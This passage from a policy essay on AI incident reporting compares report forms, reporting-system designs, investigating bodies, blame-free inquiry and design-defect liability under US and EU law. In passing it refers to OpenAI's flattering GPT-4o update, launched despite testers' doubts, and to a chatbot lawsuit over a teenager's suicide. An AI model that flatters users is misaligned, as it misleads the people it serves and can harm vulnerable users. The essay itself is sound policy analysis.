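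500,000,000 × 0.002 / 52 ≈ 19,000

users would die in an average week, nearly all for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A rule that required a report on each would bury the few cases that mattered. For chatbots, regulators need some sign of a connection, such as a conversation about suicide shortly before a death, but they need not ask for evidence of a malfunction.

### What the report forms ask about cause

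When a company reports a harm, the form influences which causes it mentions. Sidhu and colleagues compared three forms, from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET.

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Open questions at first; root causes in the final report | Detailed categories from the start, with room to expand on the data, model and system | Detailed categories from the start |
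| System | Database number, serial or batch number, software version | How people use the system, its autonomy, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents about the system, the model and the data |
| Harm | Number of users affected | Many kinds of affected groups, such as children or trade unions | Also whether people can repair the harm, whether they could have avoided it, and how often it happens |

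The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) leaves the most room to report harm that occurs without component failure. Its first question about the event is what went wrong with the system "(if applicable)". A provider can leave that part blank and still describe the effects and the likely cause. A note at the end says that submitting the form does not mean concluding that the system failed. In the final report, the provider describes the "root causes / causative factors" in its own words, so the makers of the hospital algorithm could write that they had chosen the wrong target.

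Free text on this form is hard to count, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers. A provider could write only "human error". The count of affected users is also too narrow, since it would miss patients harmed by a hospital risk score, whose users are doctors and managers.

The fixed categories on the OECD's form are easier to count, but they make reporters more likely to classify the same case as "human error". Sidhu and colleagues propose a compromise. A form could list factors for the reporter to consider, such as the data, the model, the system, the context of use and failures of governance, instead of asking only for the "likely causality". The reporter would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and could correct it in later reports. Most of these headings can be used even when nothing broke, and they would prompt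 reporters to think beyond the model. It would still be useful to add a line for recording which requirements each component met.

### How to design a reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and dams, and identifies seven choices that the designers of any incident reporting system have to make. The last column below applies these choices to harms that occur without any component failing.

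| Choice | Options | What it means when nothing has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from past incidents, or holding someone accountable | Staff may be reluctant to report a bad requirement if its author will suffer for it |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, outsiders, governments | Each may know only part of an interaction |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A system for safety alone might omit the hospital algorithm |
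| How far the risk has developed | A hazard in the system, a situation that exposes it, a near miss, or actual harm | People can report a design flaw before it hurts anyone |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A mandatory duty needs a trigger other than malfunction |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Employees may need protection to criticise a launch decision |
| What happens next | Sharing information, publishing it, auditing or taking regulatory action | Without follow-up, nobody may find out that the requirement was wrong |

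The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two usually call for opposite designs. Many companies will not voluntarily report their mistakes to a regulator that can fine them for what they reveal. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one in which companies share lessons and another in which citizens' complaints can lead to an audit.

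Several reporting systems can also catch more incidents than one. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, each for a different group, such as pilots, flight attendants or technicians. Wei and Heim cite a study in which an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that somebody else had filed.

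If two channels each catch 60% of incidents and miss the rest independently, together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

The gain would be smaller if both channels missed the same cases. Neither patients nor hospitals were likely to notice the hospital algorithm's flaw, for example, so a third channel for researchers with access to the data would probably help more than another complaints line.

AI has fewer reporting channels than most of these industries. Wei and Heim found that eight of the nine industries had reporting systems beyond independent databases. In AI, most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies that hold the evidence.

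### Who would investigate

CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals and organisations, and reports from the public. CSET found that the health sector's reliance on voluntary reporting had left some incidents unreported and produced data that could not be compared. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate the most significant AI incidents, look for root causes and recommend safety measures, an idea taken from the transport sector's existing investigation boards.

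A smaller experiment could begin in Utah, where the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempts some companies from certain rules while they test AI products under its supervision. In 2026 the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, published a plan for investigating harm caused by generative AI in this scheme. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes teams of government officials, developers and industry experts who would look for root causes rather than concentrate on enforcement. The plan covers direct harm from a system's development, deployment or outputs, so harm could be investigated even if nothing malfunctioned. Companies in the scheme would pledge to publish the investigators' findings.

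Lawmakers have given two regulators a larger role. New York's RAISE Act provides for an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) strengthens the AI Office, which now supervises most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in this group must send incident reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

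| | Powers | Records | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's proposed agency | Investigate significant incidents and recommend changes | Standardised incident reports, and possibly data that software collects automatically | Root-cause analysis, on the model of transport investigators |
| Aspen's plan for Utah | Investigate jointly with the company, which pledges to publish the findings | Whatever evidence the participating companies provide (inferred) | Government officials, developers and industry experts |
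| EU AI Office | Enter premises, question staff, order companies to explain and give access to their systems, and impose daily penalties | Books, data and other documents, which it can order companies to keep | Its own staff, plus outside experts and auditors |

The AI Office has by far the strongest powers of the three. Its daily penalties can reach 5% of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover, which gives the company a strong reason to hand over the requirements and test results. But the Office may open a formal investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a company has broken the Act. It can request information before that, but its task is enforcement. If a product followed every rule and still hurt people, the Office might find no violation and stop, as the FAA might have done with the helicopter route over Washington. The NTSB can investigate without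 suspecting anyone of breaking a rule.

CSET's agency would not have this limit, but CSET does not specify in the summary of its proposal whether the agency could compel evidence. It would need that power, because a company has little reason to volunteer notes from the meeting where it chose a requirement. Sidhu and colleagues list organisational records that would help, including changes made after launch, the risks the company assumed, and who could approve or escalate a decision. An investigator of the GPT-4o update would have needed these records to learn how testers' doubts reached the people who approved the launch.

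Utah would have an easier way to press developers to cooperate, since it could make an exemption conditional on cooperation. The plan's joint teams resemble the NTSB's party system, and Utah could keep the developers out of the final analysis, as the NTSB does with its parties.

Any of these bodies would also need people who can question a design that works as intended. Machine-learning engineers can find a defect in a model, but investigating the hospital algorithm also required knowing how US health spending differs by race. A case like San Antonio would need a specialist in how drivers divide their attention.

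### Learning and blame

The best-known argument for investigating without assigning blame comes from aviation. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. If someone unintentionally breaks an FAA rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will usually not impose a penalty, as long as no crime or accident was involved. NASA's role matters because it cannot punish anyone. Under these conditions, a pilot who has twice misread the same chart may report it, and NASA can then warn others that the chart is confusing.

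This protection is particularly useful when no component has failed. After a breakdown, investigators can often examine the broken part, but when a requirement was wrong, much of the evidence is in people's memories: who suggested it, what alternatives they considered and which doubts they kept to themselves. The Army instructor who admitted sometimes reporting traffic in sight before seeing it gave the NTSB information that no instrument had recorded.

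Critics worry that investigators who never assign blame will produce accounts in which "the system did it", everyone acted reasonably given what they knew, and the company promises better procedures. Like Raji and colleagues, these critics object to letting makers set their own standard. People who profit from a harmful requirement may choose a similar one again if they face no consequences. OpenAI, for example, called its launch of the flattering model a wrong decision without saying who made it.

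The critics are right that an explanation is not a penalty, and a company may need both before it changes. But investigations meant to assign blame do not reliably hold designers responsible either. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, whose poor safety culture the NTSB had described. Blame tends to fall on the person whose mistake is easiest to prove, who is seldom the person who wrote the requirements.

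One way to settle the dispute is to have one institution explain how the harm came about and protect the people who talk to its investigators, while courts decide who pays. This works only if courts can hold a company responsible for a product that did what it was built to do.

### How design-defect law answers the critics

US product liability law has long had a category for harms from products that meet their specifications. Courts in most states distinguish manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when a factory leaves a bolt out of a ladder. It has a design defect if the ladder is dangerous even when the factory builds it exactly as designed. This distinction is close to the one between a component failure and a design flaw. Showing that a product met its specification is a defense only against a manufacturing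 defect claim.

To prove a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that the maker could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design. Many courts compare costs and benefits. Suppose that a stricter rule for monitoring drivers would cost a carmaker $4 per car and cut the risk of a fatal crash over the car's life from five in a million to three in a million. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected benefit per car is

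(5 − 3) / 1,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $20.

A carmaker that saved the $4 would struggle to defend its design. Juries rarely have such clear figures, and some courts ask instead what an ordinary consumer would expect. Either test applies to the design as well as the individual car.

Courts had been unsure whether product liability law applies to chatbots, because many software companies say they provide a service or publish speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed without requiring her to show that the software had malfunctioned. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle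 in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective, and the ruling does not bind judges elsewhere.

The EU has removed much of this uncertainty. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and claimants don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

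Courts applying the directive must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, what it may learn after its release, and how other products that people are likely to use with it will affect it. Even when no component has failed, a claimant could therefore argue that a product that was safe on its own became dangerous in a predictable combination, and the maker can't answer that argument just by showing that each part passed its own test.

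Claimants are still at a disadvantage when nothing malfunctioned. If an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, a court must presume that the product was defective, unless the maker can disprove it. Someone harmed by a bad design has to establish the defect another way. A court can make the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule, if the company refused to disclose evidence the court had ordered, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

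The directive also covers only some harms, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination alone is not enough, so a patient whom the hospital algorithm ranked too low would have to show that missing the extra care had made them ill or sicker. That is hard to prove for one person, even when the pattern across thousands is clear. Anti-discrimination law would fit the case better, but the US government has been weakening its enforcement.

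Design-defect law therefore answers part of the critics' objection. An investigator can write that every component met its specification without excusing the company that wrote the specification, and for physical injuries that finding may support a claim. But if a company knows that a court can order it to disclose a memo about testers' doubts in a liability case, its staff may stop writing such memos, which is the problem protected inquiries are meant to solve.

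In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use a later safety improvement as evidence that the original design was defective, so a company can correct a flaw without strengthening the case against itself. Under the EU directive, by contrast, courts may take a recall or other safety measure into account. The EU rule gives a company some reason to hesitate before fixing a design, but if it waits, more people may be hurt and bring claims.
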